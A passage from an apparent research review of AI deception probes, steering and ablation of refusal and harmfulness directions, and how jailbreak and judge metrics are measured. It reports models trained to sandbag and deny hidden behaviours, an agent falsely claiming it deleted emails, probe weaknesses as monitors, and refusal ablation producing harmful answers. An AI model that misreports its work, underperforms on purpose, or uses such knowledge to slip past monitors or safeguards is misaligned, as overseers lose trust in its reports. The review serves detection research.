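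All four chat models failed the requirement that steering, alignment search and attribution patching agree. Steering and alignment search correlated with each other at 0.44 to 0.80, but attribution patching correlated with neither (−0.20 to 0.05). It's unclear how much this counts against the probes, because the three methods also disagreed in a separate control where interventions changed refusal by 70.8 percentage points on Llama and 45.8 on Gemma. The requirement may be too strict, or attribution patching may measure these effects poorly.

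### The first deception probes

The standard method for detecting deception comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes how it works. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserts the same prewritten statement as its reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The researcher trains the probe to classify, from the model's activations, which instruction the model received. The training data leaves out the last five tokens, so the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

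The probe transferred well to more realistic tests, such as a simulated trader that conceals insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. But Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies and, in later tests, raised false alarms on fiction and role-play.

The published detection rate was at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. The method scores each reply by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across replies. Correcting the error lowered detection on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. This kind of error doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

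Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, covers a wider range of lies, including some from models trained to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, Kretschmar's group found that this kind of probe was close to chance in many settings. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

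Some of the labels in Liars' Bench may be wrong. One scenario uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. If a model answers correctly under neutral wording but incorrectly when the prompt stresses the potential for harm, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for samples from Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model's answers differed from the key on 34% of samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model can also be wrong, but if a third of the lies were mislabelled, even an accurate detector would score poorly.

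### What counts as a deceptive example

Smith and colleagues consider the lack of reliable labels the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors. They compare deception in models with deception in animals and people. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. They want a detector to catch only the poker player's kind of deception, but all three can look alike from outside. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour changes too.

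An early version of the hazardous-knowledge scenario shows how an answer can be mislabelled as deception. The prompt said that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and it asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which counted as deception, but then explained that its answer was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". That explanation would be unlikely in an attempt to fool the user. The wrong letter may have been a way to refuse while still following the instruction to give a letter.

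Smith and colleagues also looked for signs that models take role-play prompts for fiction or tests. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from the MASK benchmark and asked it to guess each author's job. It often guessed AI safety researcher, but rarely did so for prompts from real applications.

Kretschmar and colleagues, like Hollinsworth and colleagues, respond to these labelling problems by targeting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Another option is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, where it may state that it is going to lie. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models but point out that it labels all deception that the reasoning doesn't state as honest. A detector that passed a test using these labels might recognise only deception that the model had put into words.

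In reply, Cooney and colleagues accept that a high-confidence claim about what a model believes needs very strong evidence. But they also describe a weaker aim, which is to use a detector as one of several tools for finding misbehaviour. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the detector responds to lying itself or to something that usually accompanies it.

### Lies with a verified belief behind them

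Cooney and colleagues also tried to meet the stricter standard. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. For example, some deliberately did badly on maths questions asked in English, and others treated every user as a woman. These models reason before they answer, and the researchers kept only the replies in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

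The written reasoning could be a trained habit, so the researchers also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. One test asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained gender in 60% of such cases and Qwen 3.6 in 78%. Other researchers had trained an older model to believe the user was female, and it assumed a male user 23% of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. These results are good evidence of belief, although the belief may not have been active in every reply.

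They compared the Goldowsky-Dill probe with two other detectors that don't read the reasoning. One is a new probe that reads the activations at the moment when the model answers the question "did you lie?". The other asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers. These are the median results:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
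|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes ranked trained lies equally well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but one had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and the other, the Goldowsky-Dill probe, had 0.52, barely above chance. The difference comes from the thresholds, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. If the false positive rate had stayed at 1%, the Goldowsky-Dill probe would have caught only about 5% of the lies.

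Training wasn't the only cause of the drop. Cooney and colleagues took a Qwen model without this training and told it to hide that it knew the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions were also near chance on this model, so they seem to fail on this type of lie whether the model is trained or told to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training did cause its later drop.

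A judge model that read the reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that showed in the reasoning, which gives this judge an advantage and fits Smith and colleagues' objection. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on prompted lies, the judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.74 to 0.84. A probe can therefore be much more accurate than a judge when the model doesn't write down its reasons.

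### One probe for every kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether a different training instruction would produce a better probe. They first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions' share was 71.0%.

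They then wrote 57 pairs of instructions, 23 of them based on a list of deception types such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen on separate data, gave 0.721. Picking the best of the type-based probes for each dataset gave 0.797.

The last figure is too optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 23 candidates for each dataset by its score on that same dataset, and some would look good by luck. Still, the gains varied in a way that luck alone doesn't explain. On one set of plainly instructed lies, the standard probe already scored 0.984, and no instruction improved it by more than 0.001. On MASK questions about known facts, it scored 0.374, and instructions about lying under pressure raised that to 0.697. A developer who knows which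 kind of lie to expect can probably do better than the standard probe, but more varied training data alone is not enough. When Cooney and colleagues tried Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

The wording of the training prompts can reverse a comparison between models. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Across four Qwen models, changing only the wording of the prompts that represented normal use moved the correlation between the score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. This is a reason for caution about Cooney and colleagues' finding that lie detectors work better on more capable models, although one unlucky choice of wording is unlikely to explain that trend, since they found it for four very different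 detectors across 31 models.

### When telling the truth is also doing the task

Jayabahu shows that a probe score of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, can have a simpler explanation than the model hiding the truth from the probe. In a small game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task requires are always the same. A probe trained only on these cases could be reading either, and no amount of extra data of the same kind would settle which. With a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that reads the required answer will rank the truth backwards. For any probe trained on ally cases and tested on rival cases:

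AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained on both ally and rival cases scored 1.000 on the rival cases, so the model's activations still contained the truth. A probe trained only on ally cases scored 0.006 on the same activations, which alone could have suggested that this information was missing or inverted.

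Tests on honest data wouldn't have exposed the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive the rival. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording and a probe trained on another both got every ally case right, but on the rival cases the probe trained on the same wording scored 0.080 and the other scored 0.986.

Training on both kinds of cases requires labelled examples of the model lying, which a developer who has never caught a model lying won't have. The game is also very simple, and its prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may just be reading a copy of the input. When a prompted Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this ambiguity explains the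 low scores in other studies, but the result means that a score below chance is not enough to show that a model has stopped representing the truth.

### High AUROC, few detections

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents that carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. The agents face pressure, such as a broken file or an order from a supposed superior. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the messages it was asked to remove. A judge model compared each report with the record of the agent's actions.

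The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained such a claim. A second detector combined this probe with probes for concealment and evasive wording, and had an AUROC of 0.943. Zhang and colleagues also reported how many deceptive runs each detector caught at three thresholds:

| False positive rate per turn | False claims caught | Any deception caught |
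|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 17.9% (7 of 39) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 35.9% (14 of 39) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 74.4% (29 of 39) |

At the strictest threshold the probe missed 30 of the 37 false claims, despite an AUROC of 0.979. The AUROC averages over all pairs of one deceptive and one honest run, and most honest runs are easy to rank below a deceptive one. Detection at a low false positive rate depends almost entirely on the few honest runs with the highest scores. The percentages are also imprecise because there are only 37 positive cases. The 95% confidence interval for the 56.8% runs from roughly 41% to 71%.

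The table gives false positive rates per turn but detection rates per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms occurred independently at 2% per turn, about 28% of honest runs would trigger at least one. Given the AUROC, the true figure must be much lower. At the 2% threshold, 16 of the 37 deceptive runs triggered no alarm, so they scored below every honest run that did. If a share f of honest runs triggered an alarm, these misranked pairs alone would lower the AUROC by (16/37) × f. The AUROC is only 0.021 below a perfect score, so f can't exceed about 5%, which means the false alarms were concentrated in a small number of runs.

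Even a 5% false positive rate can be high when deception is rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs are deceptive, the 2% threshold would catch about 11 of them and raise up to 49 false alarms. That may be acceptable if somebody can review 60 runs, but it wouldn't justify blocking an agent automatically.

The probe also didn't read the activations of the agents that made the false claims. Gemini's activations aren't public, so Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. The probe therefore detects how GLM represents a report that conflicts with the record, which makes it more like a low-compute judge model than a lie detector. It can't show whether Gemini internally represented its report as false.

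## Whether directions found by probes change what a model does

Even when a probe reads the activations of the model that wrote the reply, a high score shows only that the activations contain the information. Researchers can test whether that information affects the reply by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls information epiphenomenal when it is present in a model's activations but has no causal connection to the output.

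To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers can remove that information or add to it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a removal test by Elazar and colleagues, who located a feature with a probe, removed its directions from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. If the behaviour changes, the model was relying on something along those directions. Steering tests whether adding to the activations along a direction can change the output, which it might do even if the model never normally uses that direction. Both tests need random directions as a control.

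### Probing and steering directions compared

The direction that best detects a concept can be a poor choice for changing what a model does. Suppose lies and honest statements differ by the same amount in two activation entries, but the first entry has nine times the variance among statements of the same kind. If the entries are otherwise independent, the best linear probe gives the second entry nine times the weight of the first. Moving the activations a distance of 1 along the probe's direction changes the first entry by 0.11, while moving them the same distance along the difference between the two averages changes it by 0.71. If the model's answer depends only on the first entry, the probe's direction has less than a sixth of the effect of the difference between averages.

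Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, as a good probe does, while a large λ gives almost exactly Δμ, the direction that contrastive activation addition uses.

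They tried 13 values of λ, plus Δμ itself, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested truthfulness using answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment using Yelp reviews. They measured the steering effect as the change in the margin between the true answer and the best false one for truthfulness, and as the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words for sentiment. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the average KL divergence on neutral sentences.

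In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction lay closer to Δμ than the best probe did. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations.

How well a probe's direction steered the model differed between truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the direction from the best probing setting moved the answers only 21% to 64% as far as the difference in mean activations (Δμ) did. For sentiment, the best probe's direction steered about as well as Δμ. An intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than Δμ, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

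These effects are all changes in the model's scores for given words or answers. Sadeghi and Becker also tested written answers. They steered the models towards "unknown" on trivia questions and counted how often a wrong answer became an abstention. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the probe direction raised abstentions by 32 percentage points in Llama, compared with 44 for Δμ. In Qwen the increases were 28 and 30 points, and in Gemma both were 18. The gap was small or absent in two of the three models, but this test changed the concept as well as the measure.

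Steering with Δμ, the difference between averages, doesn't always work either. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested steering as a way to stop AI agents from lying in their reports. Steering along Δμ or along the probe that predicted the lies either failed to reduce lying or destroyed the reports, and at the highest steering strength the lie rate rose by 0.11. Steering along a separate honesty direction did reduce lying, although that direction was worse at detecting the lies.

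A probe may score well partly by using activations that have little influence on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) identified the directions with the most influence and trained probes that could use only those. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the probes' directions steered the model much better, especially in early and middle layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also found that the features best aligned with a single truth probe had less influence on behaviour than some others. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, and ablated different sets of them. Ablating features chosen partly by how active they were flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as ablating those best aligned with the probe.

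### Ablation under user pressure

Models sometimes drop a correct answer because the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction behind this behavior in eight models in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They asked trivia questions and then objected to the answer, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A judge model classified the second reply as correct, incorrect, withdrawn or unclear, and they counted a change from correct to incorrect as a reversal.

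For questions on which a model sometimes reversed and sometimes held firm, they subtracted the average activations in the two cases. Comparing within questions keeps the direction from merely detecting hard questions. They scored each direction on questions left out of the fitting and decided in advance that an AUROC of 0.70 was the minimum for a usable one. They then ablated the direction at every layer in three models:

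| Model | AUROC | Reversals before ablation | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only Qwen 7B shows a clear effect, with about 27% fewer reversals. The share of its replies that committed to no answer fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model didn't become more evasive. But most reversals remained, so the direction is at most part of what causes them.

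Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts whether ablating its direction will have an effect. The direction in Qwen 1.5B was statistically significant in a shuffled-label test, yet ablating it had no detectable effect. They decline to name a general quality threshold, and their data couldn't support one because each score comes from a different model, and the models also differ in size, training or both.

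The null result for Qwen 1.5B is also weak. Its confidence interval includes −4.8, so the ablation could have worked as well there as in Qwen 7B. The interval for Llama excludes an effect of that size, so the main evidence for a threshold between 0.710 and 0.778 is one Llama model and one Qwen model. Those two scores come from 84 and 75 questions and have no confidence intervals. The software used in the Llama test also caused 13% of replies to degenerate into repetition, with and without the ablation.

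A better test would compare stronger and weaker directions within one model. Testing another model, such as Qwen2.5 14B, would also help. Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that ablating a direction with an AUROC of 0.720 in that model would have no effect, but they postponed the run to stay within their budget.

### Refusal openings and the knowledge behind them

A direction can strongly affect the first word of a reply but affect the rest much less. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied Qwen3 1.7B on factual questions, many about events after its training data ended. The model either refused, usually with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", or answered, often wrongly. A probe on the activations before the first word predicted whether the model would refuse or answer 7.4 points more accurately than the best prediction from the question alone.

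Kazei then pushed the activations along the probe's direction once, at the last token of the prompt, and let the model write normally from there. These are the results of the strongest push each way, with 30 questions in each row:

| Reply without steering | Push | Opens like a refusal | Judge's verdict on the whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Towards refusal | 100% | 30% refusals |
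| Correct answer | Towards refusal | 100% | 53% correct, 33% wrong |
| Refusal | Away from refusal | 0% | 77% wrong, 17% refusals |
| Correct answer | Away from refusal | 0% | 93% correct |

Pushing the activations would have succeeded on every wrong answer if measured by a refusal-token score, but the judge found refusals in fewer than a third of the replies. The rest opened with words like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer anyway. When Kazei forced replies to start with a refusal opening without changing the activations, about a third again became refusals. The push therefore seems to work by changing the first word, which then influences the rest of the reply.

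When the push stopped the model from refusing, it didn't supply the missing knowledge. The model mostly made up an answer, and only about two of the 30 replies were correct. It is less clear whether pushing towards refusal leaves knowledge intact. About half of the correct answers still appeared after a refusal opening, so the push doesn't reliably erase the fact. The others may have been lost because the new opening led the model to say something else, but we can't tell from one greedy reply per question whether the fact was still available.

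The results differ for Gemma 2 2B, where a very large push turned 87% of wrong answers into responses judged to be refusals. More moderate pushes did this for 30% to 40% of wrong answers, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions.

Kazei studied refusals due to missing knowledge, which may work differently from refusals of harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in models with seven to nine billion parameters. At the layer where the two refusal directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. This similarity makes it plausible that pushing a model towards safety refusal also works partly by changing the opening of its response. But Arditi and colleagues' ablation, which acted on every token, also led to harmful answers,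 so it changed much more than the first word.

### When refusal changes and the reading stays

An intervention can also change a model's behaviour while barely changing an internal measurement. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the request. At the end of the request, activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model went on to accept had activations similar to those it would refuse. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

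Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, the researchers turned each request into a question about harm. For example, they told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

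The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction doesn't just trigger refusals, because refusals don't start with that word. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement. "No" resembles a refusal, and in the researchers' example the refusal direction also produced "No" when the user wanted to make a bomb. If the direction simply makes "No" more likely, the cake answer would stay the same even if the model's judgement changed. In a discussion under their post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers agreed that the direction may act shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens.

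Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the models' internal reading of harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found the same for models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Across 12 small models from four families, including the edited ones, probes for harmful requests had an average AUROC of 0.982. Each edited model's score was within 0.003 of the original chat model's.

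This shows that the information remains readable, but not that the model still judges the request to be harmful. Removing refusal doesn't remove the harmful words from the prompt, and a probe that responds to those words would keep its score. Llorente-Saguer included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which makes it harder for a probe to score well from wording alone but doesn't rule that out.

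Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, also tested the models' moral judgements. In OLMo 3 7B, ablating the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but changed accuracy on moral judgements by only two points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same ablation lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60.4%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%. Refusal and moral judgement therefore seem less separate in some models than in others.

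The harmfulness direction also had mixed results in later tests. Reblitz-Richardson used it to flip 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in an initial test on Llama 3.1 8B. When the Llama test was repeated with pushes of matched size and a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction flipped no judgements.

Internal readings can differ even when behaviour is the same. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one of two copies of a model on 1,000 harmful examples, then gave both copies the same safety training. Afterwards, both had attack success rates near zero. The researchers translated the activations during each reply into the 20 most likely words and counted those that named harmful goals or methods. Averaged over the later layers, the copy trained on harmful examples had slightly more of these words, by at most 0.106 out of 20 across three model sizes.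 When both copies received further harmful training, that copy's attack success rate also rose faster at first. The earlier harmful training could have produced both differences, so whatever the words reflect may not have caused the faster rise.

### What a null steering result can mean

If steering along a probe's direction changes nothing, the model may not use that direction, or the steering may have been too weak. Jayabahu steered with a truth probe that had a perfect AUROC and found no consistent effect in a first set of tests. The maximum steering strength in those tests was 8.6% of the typical size of the activations, whereas Kazei started at about 30% and needed about 90% for nearly every reply to begin like a refusal. The two studies used different models and behaviours, so their steering strengths aren't directly comparable, but the gap shows that a null result from weak steering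 rules out little. Reblitz-Richardson attributes an earlier null result for the harmfulness direction to weak steering.

The same coefficient can also change a model's activations by different amounts, because directions differ in length. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore scales each direction so that one unit equals the gap between the two groups it separates.

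Very strong steering can also hide an effect. If it makes a model answer "A" to every question, and "A" is the honest option in half of them, the average honesty rate is 50%, which may be what it was before. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of cancellation a "fake null". In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), the share of honest outcomes peaked at a steering strength of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonesty fell further but more outcomes were invalid, so a researcher who measured only the dishonesty rate would have favoured 2.5.

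An intervention's effect also depends on the layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harmfulness direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model, and its effect on refusal tokens faded before the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, Reblitz-Richardson replaced activations from harmful requests with those from matching harmless ones. This consistently lowered the internal refusal signal in earlier layers but not at layer 16, apparently because the refusal was already determined by then.

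Pushing a model along a direction sometimes has an effect that the chosen measure misses. At Kazei's smallest dose towards refusal, the share of wrong answers that opened like a refusal rose from 10% to 50%, but the judge's count of refusals rose only from zero to four out of 30. A study that reported only the judge's count could easily have dismissed the effect as noise. In Jayabahu, the model already lied to the rival every time, so the test could detect a push towards truth but not one towards lying.

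Ablating a direction may also have no effect because the model holds the same information elsewhere. Llorente-Saguer extracted two harm directions from the same layer, one from the largest activations across the prompt and one from the last token. They were 73 degrees apart, and both detected harmful requests well. Removing the last-token direction left detection from the rest of the prompt almost unchanged. If ablating one such direction had no effect on refusal, the model could still be using the other.

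A direction can be good enough for a monitor even if the model doesn't use it. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, points out that failing to steer a model with a feature weakens claims about what causes the behaviour, but doesn't show that the feature is useless for detection. However, further training could change the behaviour without changing the monitor's reading, as happened when Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests.

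## Why measures disagree and how to plan for it

Two measures of the same experiment can disagree for three reasons. They may measure different things, such as the wording of a reply and the harm it could do. They may summarise the same replies differently, for example if one uses the average reply and the other uses the worst of a hundred. At least one of them may also be inaccurate. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies. More accurate labels, for example, won't reconcile two measures of different things.

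### Different targets

In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent is about to take an action, such as uploading a file. The two situations in each pair differ in one fact that determines whether the action is safe, such as whether a policy permits the upload. The researchers asked each model for a verdict, "allow" or "block", and separately let it choose what to do next.

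With GLM-4.7-Flash, the unsafe fact raised the share of "block" verdicts from 0.6% to 59.4%. But when the model chose its own next step, it took the action in 100% of the safe cases and 98.3% of the unsafe ones. The two results are compatible, since a model can recognise a risk and go ahead anyway. Wording the choice as a checkpoint decision increased the unsafe fact's effect on actions by 8.4 to 29.3 percentage points across the six models tested.

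A forced-choice score may respond to the answer letters rather than the answers. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a steering direction from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the direction fixed and reassigned the letters. If steering had changed the model's judgement, the model should have favoured the same meaning under its new letter, but it mostly kept favouring the original letter. Under the five new assignments, the shift towards the original letter was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. On a different dataset of moral judgements, however, the models' answers followed the meaning.

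Gao and colleagues also tested published steering directions on Llama 2. The refusal direction produced a large gain on A/B questions but no detectable increase in refusal in written answers. The sycophancy direction had a slightly negative A/B score but clearly increased sycophancy in written answers. Raj also found that steering written answers worked for sycophancy but not for refusal. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 replies, so poor judging is unlikely to explain the difference.

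### Different summaries

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and each reported rate must validly measure its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical analogy, in which a new treatment's two-year survival rate can be higher than the old treatment's three-year rate without the new treatment being better.

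Some jailbreak studies compare success rates based on different numbers of attempts. One reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival. But the rival method got one reply per request, while the new method got 392, from which a scoring model picked one to be judged. If each reply had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The two figures therefore can't show which method is more effective.

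Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of that experiment. The average success rate of single replies stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries varied widely. Some settings kept the same average but spread the successes over more requests, which lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for others. As with leak@k, the average and the worst case can each change without the other, even if every label is correct.

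The same problem affects baselines. In another study, plain requests to Llama 2 7B succeeded 31% of the time with one attempt each, while the best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the plain requests 50 attempts, and 83% succeeded. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't exactly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

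### The algebra of errors

Suppose a behaviour truly occurs in a share p of replies. A measure with sensitivity s flags a share s of those replies, and with a false positive rate f it also flags a share f of the others:

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a true rate of 0% is reported as 5%, and a true rate of 100% as 95%. If an intervention changes p but leaves s and f alone, then:

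change in the reported rate = (s − f) × change in the true rate

If s is greater than f, the effect shrinks but keeps its sign. A true fall in refusals from 90% to 50% would appear as a fall from 86% to 50%. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend choosing judges by s − f, known as Youden's J, because it is the share of a true difference that the judge preserves.

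The algebra is less forgiving when the intervention changes the error rates. Suppose true refusals stay at 90% and f stays at 0.05, but s falls from 0.95 to 0.50 because the model now refuses in words that the phrase list doesn't contain:

before: 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.86

after: 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.455

Reported refusals fall from 86% to 45.5%, although the model refuses exactly as often as before.

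Real error rates can change even more than that. Khan and colleagues' totals for their phrase list imply that it caught 43 or 44 of about 60 refusals at the six lowest steering strengths, but no more than one of about 10 at the highest. Its sensitivity therefore fell from about 0.7 to 0.1 or less. Because they were steering towards refusal, the missed refusals would hide an effect rather than create one.

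Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply s = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the first system, and s = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for the second. The comparison is unfair despite the equal accuracy because the judge errs more often towards "safe" on the first system and towards "harmful" on the second.

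They also cite a real reversal. Researchers had tested the same jailbreak on two Claude models and scored the replies in two ways:

| Measure | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
| Judge model | 64% | 36% |

Sonnet looks more vulnerable under the rule, and Haiku looks more vulnerable under the judge. The two measures would have ranked the models in the same order if they had targeted the same thing and each had made errors at the same rates on both models, with s above f. So either they measured different things or at least one of them had different error rates on the two models. We can't tell from the totals which of these happened or which model was safer.

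### Why precision doesn't transfer

Researchers often validate a judge by its precision, the share of flagged replies that are true cases. But precision depends on how common the behaviour is:

precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Collot and colleagues describe a judge that flagged 196 of 1,000 replies, of which 63 were real violations, so its precision was 32%. The true violation rate, including violations the judge missed, was 8.3%. With the same error rates on a set where half the replies were violations, the judge's precision would be 84%. Using that figure to correct the first result would give about 16% (19.6% × 0.84), twice the true rate. An intervention that works changes the true rate, so precision measured beforehand won't apply afterwards.

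Precision also ignores missed cases. In the refusal example above, precision is 99.4% before the intervention and 98.9% after, so a researcher who relied on it would have no reason to doubt the false effect.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, covering several kinds of jailbreak. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after each attack's rate was multiplied by the judge's precision on that attack. This is strong evidence that false alarms can distort a ranking, but the corrected rates still leave out any harmful replies that the judge missed.

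In the same paper, four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. The first judge had already removed the replies it considered safe, including most plain refusals, so the remaining ones were unusually hard to judge. The judges would probably have been more accurate on a full set.

### Correcting a reported rate

If s and f are known, the error formula can be solved for the true rate:

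true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

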